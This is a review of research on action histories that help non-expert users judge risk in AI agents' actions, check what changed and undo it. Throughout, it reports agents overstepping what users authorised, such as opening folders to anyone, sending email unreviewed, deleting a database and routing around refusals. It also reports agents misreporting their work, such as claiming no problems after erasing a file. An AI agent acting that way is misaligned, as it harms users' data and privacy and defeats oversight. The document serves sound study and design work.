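# Action histories of AI agents for non-expert users: judging risk, checking changes and undoing them

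## What is an action history, and what is it for?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions in software, whereas a chatbot only writes text. A computer-use agent works with a browser, files or other programs on a person's behalf. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that scroll through pages and tap buttons much as the person would, and notes that commercial products of this kind already modify users' files and place online orders.

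An action history is a record of what the agent did, organised for the user to read after the run. A programmer can often work out what an agent did from the system's logs. A non-expert user is someone who delegates tasks to an agent but cannot confidently read code, system logs or configuration files, and so has to rely on what the product shows.

### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

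Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The user types a request. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is an instruction to do something like run a command, open a file or search the web. If it produces a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, so that the model can choose its next action based on the result. Codex also gives the model a tool for writing and revising a plan. The loop ends when the model produces a message without another tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of actions before then.

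The closing message, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", signals that the agent has stopped. The loop he describes has no step that compares this message with the actions before it. He also points out that the agent's output is not limited to the message, because tool calls can change the machine itself. Most of what matters to the user afterwards is therefore outside the chat window, in persistent changes, meaning those that remain after the run ends. These include edited files, new programs, altered settings and emails sent to other people.

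A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the conversation grows past a limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there. After a long run, the model may therefore write its closing message with access to only a condensed version of the early steps.

### Three accounts of one event

Suppose a user asks an agent to send last year's receipts to her accountant. The files are too large to attach, so the agent gives anyone with the link access to the folder and emails the link to the accountant. There could be three different accounts of this change in access.

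| Account | What it might hold for this event |
|---|---|
| Trace: the step-by-step record of the run | A call to the storage service's sharing function with a folder identifier, the role "reader" and the scope "anyone", at 14:07:32; the service's reply; a screenshot; dozens of similar entries before and after |
| Agent-written summary: the agent's own account of its work | "I've sent your accountant the receipts for 2025." |
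| Action history: a record organised for the user | "14:07. Opened the folder Receipts 2025 to anyone with the link, in order to email it. You did not ask for this. The folder is still open. Close it?" |

All three are accurate. The summary leaves out the one thing the user would want to know. The trace includes it, but she would probably never find or understand it there.

Engineers who test agents already separate the record of a run from its result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trace as the complete record of an attempt, including tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It defines an outcome as the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

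A usable history needs both, because each misses some things. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, checks for harm by inspecting the final state of the files and settings. The paper acknowledges that this method can't detect a permission that the agent widens and later restores. If the agent had closed the receipts folder again after an hour, a before-and-after comparison would show no change, even though a stranger could have opened the folder during that hour.

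A trace has the opposite weakness, because it may record a command but not what the command did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, gives the example of an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The component's script silently reads a secret key and alters the user's configuration, but the only visible command is an ordinary build command. In one of the reports, the agent claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

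### What a non-expert needs the history for

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, December 2024) lists twelve problems that people and agents have in making themselves understood to each other. The list is based on the researchers' experience of building agents and on earlier literature, and includes no measurements of users. The paper's central idea is common ground, a term from the psychology of conversation for the knowledge that two parties share and know that they share. Five of the problems concern what the agent must convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether there were side effects or other changes to the environment, and whether it achieved the goal.

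An action history mainly concerns side effects and changes, and partly the goal. A side effect is a change or disclosure that the agent caused and the user did not ask for. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that books a flight as told but also signs the user up for a new credit card to get a better deal. One remedy they suggest is a summary afterwards of significant changes, particularly irreversible ones. This is close to an action history, though they don't specify its form.

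Such a record should help a non-expert do three things. The first is to judge risk by seeing which actions could cause harm, what they could harm, and whether anything needs to be done about it. The second is to check what changed, including changes she never requested. The third is to undo an action or, where that is impossible, repair its effect with a compensating action such as a refund or a correction email.

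These jobs require different information. An agent that reads a file of passwords and sends the contents to a stranger may change nothing on the computer, so a complete list of changed files would not show the leak. A complete list can also fail to show the user that one widened permission matters more than forty renamed photographs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of people without professional software backgrounds, sorts agent actions by everyday consequences such as spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The study applies these categories to permissions granted in advance, but they would also suit a record read afterwards.

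Undoing a change also requires an earlier version to go back to, and the user has to know that it exists. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% described harm that was partly or wholly permanent, 29% described harm that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described harm that was easy to repair. People seldom write public reports about trivial losses, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the reports came from users of coding agents, many of whom had version control (software that keeps earlier copies of files), whereas non-experts often have no such copies.

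### Why a correct result is not enough

The obvious check after a run is to look at the result, such as whether the flight is booked, the report reads well, or the accountant has the receipts. Bansal and colleagues separate this from the question of whether the agent caused side effects, and recent tests of agents provide some data on the difference.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models through 201 simulated office tasks and counted changes that went beyond what the user had authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. Ambiguous requests carried the highest risk, but tasks with a clear request and a trap in their structure still produced unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs on average. Because the benchmark contains traps, these figures cannot be used as rates for everyday work. The first two figures are close, so in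 this test an agent's success was very weak evidence that it had done no damage. A user who checked only the result would have accepted unauthorised changes in roughly one in eight successful runs.

*VeriHarm-Bench* calls the same combination "harmful success" and looks for deleted files, widened permissions and changed settings after apparently successful tasks. Each test checks for only one designated harm, so the reported rates are probably too low. The benchmark also counts trivial and severe harms equally.

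In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed only later, and 8% remained unaware. The 83% figure probably overstates how often users notice harm at once, because somebody has to notice a harm before it can be reported. The cases in which the user never noticed are known because security researchers described them, and they typically involve the silent theft of passwords or keys.

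### The gulf of evaluation and the problem of trust

In human-computer interaction research, the gulf of evaluation is the gap between what a system did and what its user can tell it did. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a small preliminary study. Eight people worked with a spreadsheet agent that paused after every step, described the step in plain language and highlighted the affected cells. Four still complained that they could not see the logic behind the new values. Six of the eight used spreadsheets daily, and six came from computer science or electrical engineering. The gulf is presumably wider for someone with neither daily spreadsheet experience nor a technical background.

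The gulf matters because it makes trust hard to calibrate. Trust is calibrated when it is high after the agent did well and low after it did badly. Overreliance is one failure of calibration, in which the user accepts the agent's work even though it is wrong or harmful. A user who cannot tell a good run from a bad one will base her trust on other things, such as the confident tone of the closing message.

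Showing users more information does not always help them. Sabouri and colleagues draw on two earlier results about AI advice in general. Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces which forced people to think reduced overreliance, but that people preferred the less demanding interfaces, with which they performed worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues' explanation is that people check when checking is easy enough to seem worthwhile, and otherwise accept what the AI gives them. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a user's social media and reports every draft and schedule change. Among dozens of updates, the user overlooks the important one, which says that a post has been moved to the day of a sensitive industry event. Users could easily make the same mistake with an action history of several hundred lines that all look alike. There is still little evidence on whether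 real action histories improve people's trust.

### Why permission prompts do not replace a record

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Even a user who has approved every step may need a record of those steps later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the 97% figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers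 may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Even an attentive user has trouble judging an approval prompt, because it appears before the action has had any effect she can see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, the form that gives the user the least information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, sharing the receipts folder looks harmless unless the user remembers that she also keeps her bank statements there. Permission is also a poor measure of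 whether an action belonged to the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed what the user asked for, and that they tend to look for another route after a refusal.

Prompts are also becoming rarer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompting, an automated reviewer over which the user has little or no control. Anthropic made such a reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. In the company's own test, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The other 11% would have run without anyone seeing them first, and the user could have found out about them only from a record afterwards. In interviews for *What Did It Actually Do?*,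 Peng and Li (2026) found that people do ask for such a record.

Sabouri and colleagues disagree with the emphasis on reviewing an agent's work afterwards. They argue that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, because an error that is easy to see at the step where it occurs is hidden in the finished result. Sixteen people used both their step-by-step spreadsheet agent and an equally capable baseline agent, and reported catching errors that a final review would have missed. This is a fair objection to histories that show only end results, but it applies less to agents that work overnight or in the background, when nobody is there to take part. The study also compared participation with a baseline agent, not with a well-made history, so it leaves open which of those would work better.

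However it is designed, an action history cannot stop a mistake, because it records actions only after they happen. If an agent emails the wrong person, the user can learn from the history that the message went out, but can then only send a second email. Bansal and colleagues want agents to ask permission before costly or irreversible actions, which would give the user a chance to stop them.

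## What do non-expert users misunderstand about what an agent did?

People come to an action history with a mental model of the agent, a working picture of what it can do and how it behaves. They form much of this model before the first task. A user who believes her agent asks before every important step has no reason to look for steps it took without asking.

Peng and Li studied these beliefs directly, using the case of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. It can run commands, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages by email, WhatsApp or Telegram. Users extend it by installing "skills", add-ons that other people publish.

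### Risk from before installation to after removal

Before interviewing anyone, Peng and Li collected five types of material about OpenClaw: official documentation, security advisories and incident reports, security researchers' reports on malicious add-ons, news coverage, and tutorials and discussion posts. For each event they noted what was at stake (files, passwords, money), at what stage of using the agent the risk arose, what kind of harm it was, and how strong the evidence was. They used documentation and first-hand technical reports to establish what the software does, and news and tutorials mainly to learn how people come across it. They don't say how many items they collected, so we can't tell from the corpus how often each kind of problem occurs.

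From this material they derived an account of risk in five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the user may not realise |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | She hears about the agent from the news, tutorials, friends or paid installers | What the agent will be able to read and change |
| Installation | She adds the agent and its skills, sometimes with a single command | Whether a skill runs code, installs other software or widens the agent's powers |
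| Configuration | She or a helper connects folders, browser profiles, accounts and keys | What the agent may touch in this particular setup |
| Use | The agent carries out tasks, partly guided by skills, web pages and documents | Side effects, and steps that go beyond the task |
| After use | Logs, stored memory, installed software and changed settings remain | What changed, what is still there and whether removal was complete |

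A history that begins with the user's request covers only the last two stages at best. For example, a friend might connect the user's browser profile while setting up the agent, and a month later the agent might read the user's saved passwords. A record of that run could show that the agent read the passwords, but not how it got access to them.

Peng and Li then interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38, recruited through university mailing lists, social media, online AI communities and personal referrals. They ranged from people with little technical background to experts who had deployed agents themselves. Several had used OpenClaw or a similar agent, while others knew such agents only from tutorials, news reports, installation services or friends. The interviewers showed participants rough sketches of a history and asked about two scenarios, one in which an agent installs somebody else's skill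 and another in which it gets a programming project running on the user's machine. Much of what participants said was therefore about what they expected an agent to do, rather than a record of what one had done to them.

### What users think they have handed over

Peng and Li report that 14 of the 16 participants came to these agents because of urgency, pressure or social influence rather than a judgment about safety. They spoke of staying employable or keeping up with colleagues, though a few were simply curious.

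Non-technical participants often saw installation as a chore to get through or hand to someone else. They then relied on their trust in a friend, a tutorial or a paid installer instead of their own understanding, and one described asking a technical person for help as their main protection. The only count reported is 2 of 16, for easy installation, so it is unclear how many people this finding describes. Still, it means the person reading a history may never have seen the settings that control what the agent can do.

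Skills caused the clearest confusion. Twelve of the 16 recognised that an agent could be risky but had no concrete idea of what a skill can do. They could not say whether it was more like a browser extension, a script, a software package or text that tells the agent how to behave. A script can change the computer directly, whereas text can do so only through the agent. A skill may combine instructions with extra software and setup steps, so several of these descriptions could be partly right for the same skill.

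Technical participants knew more, but they rarely inspected a skill closely. They tended to judge it by its popularity, a polished tutorial or an official look. Some named protective measures such as a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can reach) but could not explain what it would protect them from. In an earlier study of chatbots with third-party add-ons, which Peng and Li cite, Xingyi Wang and colleagues (2025) found that simplified mental models can go along with higher trust and fewer concerns. If the same holds for agents, the users who understand them least may also be the least likely to open a history.

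Participants also underestimated how much an agent can do once it starts. Many first described it as an advanced chatbot, and some assumed that it would stop and ask before each meaningful step. They revised this view when the researchers mentioned editing settings or installing packages. They readily thought of documents and API keys, the codes that let one program use another service, but were more likely to forget saved browser passwords, scheduled tasks, programs running in the background, and settings that load each time someone opens a command window. A history that lists such an item without explaining it would probably mean little to them.

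Incident reports contain the same mismatch between what users think they have delegated and what the agent does. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. One kind, "boundary violation", covers agents that reached or acted beyond what users understood they had delegated. The researchers first put cases where users could not tell what an agent could access in a separate category, but merged the two because the breakdown was the same.

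### Why users lose track of a run

Users can watch an agent work and still not know what it did. In the last part of their design study, Liang and colleagues asked 14 employees of a large technology company to design and try out the user experience of an agent for a coffee chain's website. They name seven participants who missed quick actions, such as an item going into the cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One expected a single item at checkout and found four. Another had switched off the markers that showed the agent's actions on the page and did not realise that it had added four croissants. Participants had to follow the web page and the chat panel at once, and several kept pausing the agent to catch up.

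More detail introduced new errors. One participant opened a debugging view and mistook the page's accessibility tree, a text description of page elements that screen readers use, for the agent's reasoning. As a result, the participant gave a wrong account of the agent's earlier actions. In another session, a participant asked for a large latte and the agent put a medium in the cart, but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large. Clearer labels might have prevented the first mistake, but they would not have helped with the latte, because a user who understood the agent's reasoning would still have thought it had added a large.

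These participants were designing prototypes under time pressure, which is harder than ordering coffee, so we can infer little from the study about how often customers would make such mistakes. But they also worked at a technology company and were paying close attention, so people with less experience would probably not do much better on the same displays.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied people more like ordinary users. Their 31 participants used chatbots often but had never used an agent. In one-hour video sessions, each person attempted two tasks with OpenAI's Operator or with Manus, another commercial agent, while thinking aloud. The tasks were simple: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

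Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one technical error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Some users also misunderstood what Operator was asking them to do. When it asked them to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides, they thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

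The agents' running logs did not clear this up. Some participants wanted progress updates and others wanted only the finished result, but people in both groups found the logs hard to read because the text was dense and nothing made the important steps stand out. One person wondered whether hiding the log would make the agent faster. Others could not follow the work because the agent used unfamiliar tools. For example, Manus built slides in HTML, the code behind web pages.

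Even so, participants liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task, and people stayed charitable even when a task failed. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of this. Users can be satisfied without understanding what happened, so a product's ratings are poor evidence that its record is clear. The confusion about "Take Over" may have been specific to the design of Operator, which OpenAI has since folded into ChatGPT's agent, but a silent failure could mislead the users of any product.

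### Actions the user would not have allowed

Users can also understand exactly what an agent did and still object to it. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) uses the term "delegation regret" for a user's complaint that the agent went beyond what she would have authorised, even if the result was good. In the study, twenty computer science undergraduates who had never used OpenClaw before tried it on five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account.

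In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named the missing preview or confirmation as the risky part. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review. In another task, the agent produced a useful schedule but also saved it as a file, and eight students expressed surprise at finding it. Some students also worried that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to their question, which left no change for them to find.

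Everyone objected to the email, but fewer than half commented on the file. The other 12 may not have noticed it, or may have noticed and not minded. Their answers don't show which, because participants were answering an open question about the most confusing or risky part of each task. The difference matters because an action history could help someone who had overlooked the file, but would only add clutter for someone who didn't care.

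The evidence for regret without error also has weaknesses. The email task had the lowest success rating, 3.7 out of 5, against at least 4.3 for each of the others, so some of the discontent may have been about the email itself. The students also did the tasks in a fixed order. But their written comments were overwhelmingly about the lack of a preview, which supports the interpretation that they regretted the action even without an error.

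### What remains, and who can repair it

Peng and Li's participants were often unsure whether they could tell what an agent had changed. Some worried less about one large mistake than about many small changes adding up until the computer behaved differently and they couldn't say why.

Participants were just as unsure about removing the agent. Uninstalling the application might leave behind installed packages, altered settings, stored passwords or background tasks, and they did not know how to check. Non-technical participants felt this most strongly, but technical ones shared the worry. Their doubt was justified because deleting a program does not generally reverse the changes it made elsewhere. Those who hoped that uninstalling would be enough were mistaken. Peng and Li also found reports of paid removal services for OpenClaw, which suggests that some users would rather pay than work out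 how to remove it themselves.

Whether users can discover and repair a change depends on both the product and their knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between moments of human involvement. They compare a journalist who could close the window when his chatbot declared its love for him with a company founder whose coding agent had finished deleting his live database before he learned of it.

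They use two terms from automation research for what people in such cases lack: observability, the ability to see what the system is doing, and directability, the ability to redirect it. They also draw on the study of conversation, where "repair" means fixing a misunderstanding, usually by letting the speaker who caused it correct it. Rephrasing is not enough once an agent has acted on someone's files or written to another person.

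All 12 kinds of failure occurred both when people were involved in each of the agent's contributions and when the agent worked largely alone, so involving people did not rule out any of them. However, the databases include only public incidents, and public reports often describe the interaction poorly. The reports show that people could not see what the agent was doing or had no way to repair the problem, but not how common this is.

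### A record afterwards or a warning before?

Participants of all backgrounds in Peng and Li's interviews wanted to see afterwards what the agent had touched, changed, downloaded and opened, and why. They preferred this to only more warnings. One wanted to know what had led to each change, because otherwise a deliberate change would look the same as a strange one. Another wanted "a summary of what is still there now" more than a log of events.

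In Pochampally and colleagues' study, however, 15 of 20 students chose better previews before actions when asked which safeguards they wanted, and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because both groups asked for help with the problem in front of them and neither study made people choose between a preview and a record. The interviewees had just looked at sketches of a timeline, a list of changed items and a permission history, which Peng and Li later developed into a prototype, AgentTrace, and tested with 12 other people. The students had just watched an agent send an email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues recommend a preview before actions that are irreversible or that other people will see, and a running activity log for things like a newly created file, which would not justify an interruption.

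Users may also want a record less in daily use than in an interview. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants wanted only the finished work.

### What 16 interviews can and cannot show

Sixteen interviews are enough to show that a misunderstanding exists and how people reason their way into it. That is useful to designers, who need to know that someone might mistake a skill for a harmless template, even if only a minority do.

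The interviews cannot show how common the misunderstanding is. Even if the 16 participants had been a random sample, a result of 12 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 48% to 93%. They were volunteers, none older than 38, and some came from online communities about AI. Peng and Li give counts for only three of their nine findings and do not say how many people were in each group, so readers cannot compare novices with experts numerically. The questions may also have shaped the answers. Someone who doesn't mention browser passwords may know that an agent could reach them but not think of it at that moment.

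The other studies strengthen particular points, but none focused on people who cannot read code or system logs, so the main gap remains. Their participants were technology employees, computer science students and frequent chatbot users. People without these technical skills would probably misunderstand more than these participants did, and they might also have different worries that studies of computer science students would not reveal.

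### The questions a history has to answer

The findings suggest nine questions that a non-expert needs answered after a run.

- Did it finish, fail or stop partway? Many of Shome and colleagues' participants did not register that Operator had failed.
- What did it do, including things I didn't ask for? Seven of Liang and colleagues' 14 participants could not accurately recall the agent's actions, and eight of Pochampally and colleagues' 20 students were surprised by a new file.
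- What did it read, and did it send anything to anyone? Students worried about unrelated financial documents, and Peng and Li's participants forgot that an agent might reach their browser passwords.
- Who or what allowed it to do that? Some of Peng and Li's participants would let somebody else install the agent, and some assumed that it would ask before each step.
- What led to this action: my request, a skill or something it read? Twelve of the 16 interviewees lacked a concrete idea of what a skill can do, and one asked for the cause of every change.
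- Which of these actions could harm me? The same 12 sensed a risk but could not connect it to anything specific.
- What is still there now, and would uninstalling the agent remove it? Peng and Li's participants doubted that they could find leftover software, settings or passwords.
- Do I need to do something, and can it still be undone? One interviewee wanted a record for exactly this purpose, and the founder in Wang and colleagues' example learned of the deletion too late to stop it.
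- How do I know that this account is true? The agent in Liang and colleagues' study claimed a large latte when there was a medium in the cart.

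## Why do tools built for developers and analysts not serve these users?

Programmers already have software for finding out why an agent failed or cost too much, and data analysts have related tools for checking an AI's calculations. Most of these tools start from the same traces that an action history would use. Peng and Li argue that offering them to everyone still wouldn't help ordinary users, because the tools are for diagnosing faults and checking analyses, whereas these users need to know what an agent with wide powers has done to their computer. Peng and Li have their own prototype to promote, but the details of the other tools mostly support their argument.

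### From recorded calls to pictures of a run

Observability tools record what happens inside a running program so that its developers can inspect it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, uses LangSmith, an observability tool for programs built on language models, to explain how an agent's log is produced. The developer puts a wrapper around the model and attaches short labels, called decorators, to functions in the code. Whenever the agent calls the model or a labelled function, LangSmith stores a span, which is a record of that operation with its type, the model involved and the larger operation it belongs to. The spans form a tree with a fixed format, but its contents, such as the user's question or the model's messages, are mostly free text.

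Giving each labeled function its own span works well for the developer who wrote the program, because she chose what to record and knows what each function is for. An agent's user doesn't know what the developer chose to record or what the functions are for. If the developer forgot to label a function, it has no span of its own, and the user can't tell that anything is missing.

Researchers have built systems to make such records easier to read, and Peng and Li describe two early ones. WaitGPT shows the code that a language model writes to analyse data as a series of steps while the code runs, so that the analyst can check and redirect the work. AgentLens summarises events from autonomous agents in layers over time and lets the viewer trace what caused an event. According to *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), AgentLens worked on the histories of simulations with many agents.

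Later tools are closer to the work people now give agents. Zhao and colleagues list IBM's Agent Trajectory Explorer (2025), which displays individual runs, and Agentflow (2026), which draws a live coding session as a branching graph. They also list systems such as Magentic-UI, in which a person and an agent plan a task together. DiLLS divides the record of several cooperating agents into three layers: activities (the overall plan and how it went), actions (the steps and their outcomes) and operations (the log entries).

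Zhao and colleagues' tool, AgentGUI, shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Each desk gives access to several views of the agent's run, from an activity feed to a technical log. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow diagram and lets the user restart the run from an earlier step.

| Tool | What goes in | What it displays | Question it helps to answer | What the reader has to know |
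|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | Calls that the developer chose to record | A tree of operations with their contents | What did my program do at each point? | How the program works; what prompts and function calls are |
| WaitGPT | Code written by a model to analyse data | The code as a sequence of steps, while it runs | Is this analysis doing what I meant? | How to analyse data |
| AgentLens | Events from autonomous agents | Layered summaries over time; traces of causes | How did this behaviour arise? | How the simulated agents work |
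| DiLLS | Records of several cooperating agents | Activities, actions and operations | Where did the run go wrong? | How agents divide up and pass on work |
| AgentGUI | Reasoning, tool calls, terminal output, files, usage data | Activity feed, timeline, technical log, console, file previews | What are my agents doing, and are they still on task? | Terminal commands and model calls |
| VibeTrace | A coding agent's actions, results, states and times | A flow diagram with failures in red, plus time and cost | What went wrong, and where should the agent start again? | Programming and common tool errors |

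The last column is an inference from what each tool displays and whom it is for.

### What the user tests measured

AgentGUI and VibeTrace both helped people understand a run. In Zhao and colleagues' test, eight participants each examined two runs by the agent Hermes, one in AgentGUI and one in Hermes's standard dashboard. The agent had trained an image classifier in one task and improved a prompt for medical questions in the other. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions per run about things like how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. Average accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, and the time per question fell from 145 seconds with the dashboard to 90 with AgentGUI.

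One participant scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%, so the gain in accuracy depends partly on one person. Participants also had five minutes to explore each interface beforehand, and they learned from the quiz where to look. A user who opens a history because something seems wrong doesn't have that guidance.

Yan and colleagues tested 20 people who had used coding agents. They answered ten multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from real coding sessions, half shown in VibeTrace and half in the text log of OpenCode, the agent on which VibeTrace runs. They got 95% of answers right with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds per answer on average, and 76% right with the log, taking about 100 seconds.

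These results are good evidence that presentation matters, because participants in both studies could find much the same information in either display. But the questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. Neither study was designed to measure whether people could spot a harmful action in a successful run or decide what to repair afterwards. The studies also didn't focus on people without technical knowledge, so we don't know whether they would benefit more or less from the clearer displays.

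### Analysts reconstruct before they judge

Gu and colleagues (2024) studied people who used an AI to analyse data. According to Peng and Li's summary, participants often reconstructed what the AI had done before deciding whether its answer was correct.

The same order probably applies to lay users. The woman whose agent sent receipts to her accountant can't decide whether the folder's new setting is a problem until she knows that the agent changed it. But an analyst who sees that the AI dropped all rows with missing values can say whether that was sound, whereas she can't evaluate the command that changed the folder's access. She does know better than any engineer what is in the folder, who the accountant is and whether strangers may read her receipts. A history should therefore describe the agent's steps in terms of her files, contacts and money, because she can judge those.

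### Technical vocabulary

One of Yan and colleagues' case studies shows how much knowledge it takes to read even a well-designed trace. An experienced user asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the comparison as a web page. The trace diagram showed three errors in red: a search service had temporarily refused further requests, a command had exceeded the permitted length, and the agent had called a tool incorrectly. The first error did no damage, because later searches worked. The other two both occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files and had tried to fit a whole document into a single command.

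The user inspected the three errors marked in red one by one, then turned to a summary at the end of the run for the explanation. A non-expert would have seen the same marks without knowing that one error was harmless and the other two were related. A message like "The web page was not created, because the agent had no permission to save files" would have helped a non-expert.

Plainer words would not fix everything, because much of what these tools display is information that a non-expert doesn't need. VibeTrace reports the cost and number of model calls for each stage, and AgentGUI has a log of tokens, the small pieces of text in which models read and write. Developers need these figures to make an agent cheaper, but the figures don't help a user who wants to know whether her photographs still exist.

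### Failures stand out, harmful successes do not

DiLLS and VibeTrace are debugging tools, which help users find the cause of something that went wrong. But when an agent deletes the wrong folder, the deletion usually succeeds, so a display that marks only failed actions would not show it in a warning colour. The size and opacity of each mark in VibeTrace represent the time and tokens that an action took. Deleting a folder can take a fraction of a second, so its mark could easily be one of the least conspicuous even if it was the most damaging action in the run.

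AgentGUI has an automated manager that could in principle catch such cases. It breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and the files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents had to produce 15 documents from an invented patient's records, and one such check raised one small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. But the scoring program checked only whether the documents were present. The manager's criteria come from the task, so a criterion such as "the accountant has received the receipts" would be met even though the folder is still open to anyone with the link.

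*APEX-Harm* (2026) places agents in 180 simulated office tasks with shared files, email, calendars and chat, and plants sensitive material and malicious instructions among them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that agents in this test often produced correct work but also took an unauthorised action. A developer looking only for failed runs would have no reason to open those traces.

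Information about failure is still useful to non-experts, since many participants in Shome and colleagues' study didn't notice that their agent had stopped. But the display must emphasise other information too.

### A sequence of steps is not a list of what remains

Traces list actions in the order they happened, but many of the questions users have afterwards are about the present state of their computer. Suppose an agent installs a program to convert some videos and schedules it to run every night. The trace would show these actions as two successful commands among hundreds of others, perhaps an hour apart. A month later, the user wants to know why her computer is busy at night. To find out from the trace, she would have to find the second command, understand it and check that no later command had cancelled it.

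AgentGUI and VibeTrace show some of an agent's results as well as its steps. AgentGUI lets its user preview the files in an agent's working folder, and VibeTrace stores the state that follows each action. But AgentGUI normally confines each agent to a sandbox, so most of what the agent can change is in one place. A personal agent may also change browser settings, online accounts and other people's inboxes, and a preview of one folder would show none of those changes.

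The gap also has a technical cause. Even a better-designed screen cannot list changes that the underlying software never recorded. In their survey of logs, Wang and colleagues found that most logging takes place inside the agent's own software, which can link a command to its task and step but cannot always show what the command did. Fewer systems monitor the agent from outside, as AgentSight does by tracking its exchanges with the model and the effects of its actions on the operating system. Outside monitoring can detect a change that the agent's own log missed, but the change must then be traced to the step that caused it. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combined both kinds of information.

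### Missing approvals and times

A user who learns that her agent has sent money will want to know whether and when she agreed to it. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues looked for such information in the published runs of three agent security benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs or records with an explicit approval | Real timestamps | State before and after a change | Whether the action is reversible |
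|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0 of 6,899 | None | None | None |
| STAC | 6 of 483 | None | None | None |
| R-Judge | 2 of 571 | None | None | None |

Kekatos and colleagues used a program to check each run against rules such as "an irreversible action requires an earlier approval". AgentDojo's runs contained no record of approvals, so the program could only flag every action of a risky type. It raised an alarm in 36 of the 123 runs without an attack (29.3%), and in 79.2% of such runs in the banking tasks. A history based on such records would show the same warning for an electricity bill that the user had told the agent to pay and for a transfer to a thief.

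These benchmarks are collections of tests, so the numbers don't measure how often commercial products lack approvals. In AgentDojo there were no approvals to record, because the user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing after that. The researchers therefore also examined τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the change. However, the permission was always a sentence in the conversation, and none of τ-bench's 26 tools was designed to record it. A display that listed only tool calls would have left out all these approvals.

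The lack of timestamps also seems to be mainly a weakness of the benchmarks. Shah and Kathrotia note that developer traces based on OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for such records, do include the time. But these traces don't include a lasting record of approvals. In their experiment, a checker that relied on the traces wrongly flagged 35% of 120 harmless runs, largely because the traces did not show that someone had approved the sensitive actions. A checker that used a richer record flagged none, though Shah and Kathrotia had designed both that record and the faults the checker was supposed to find.

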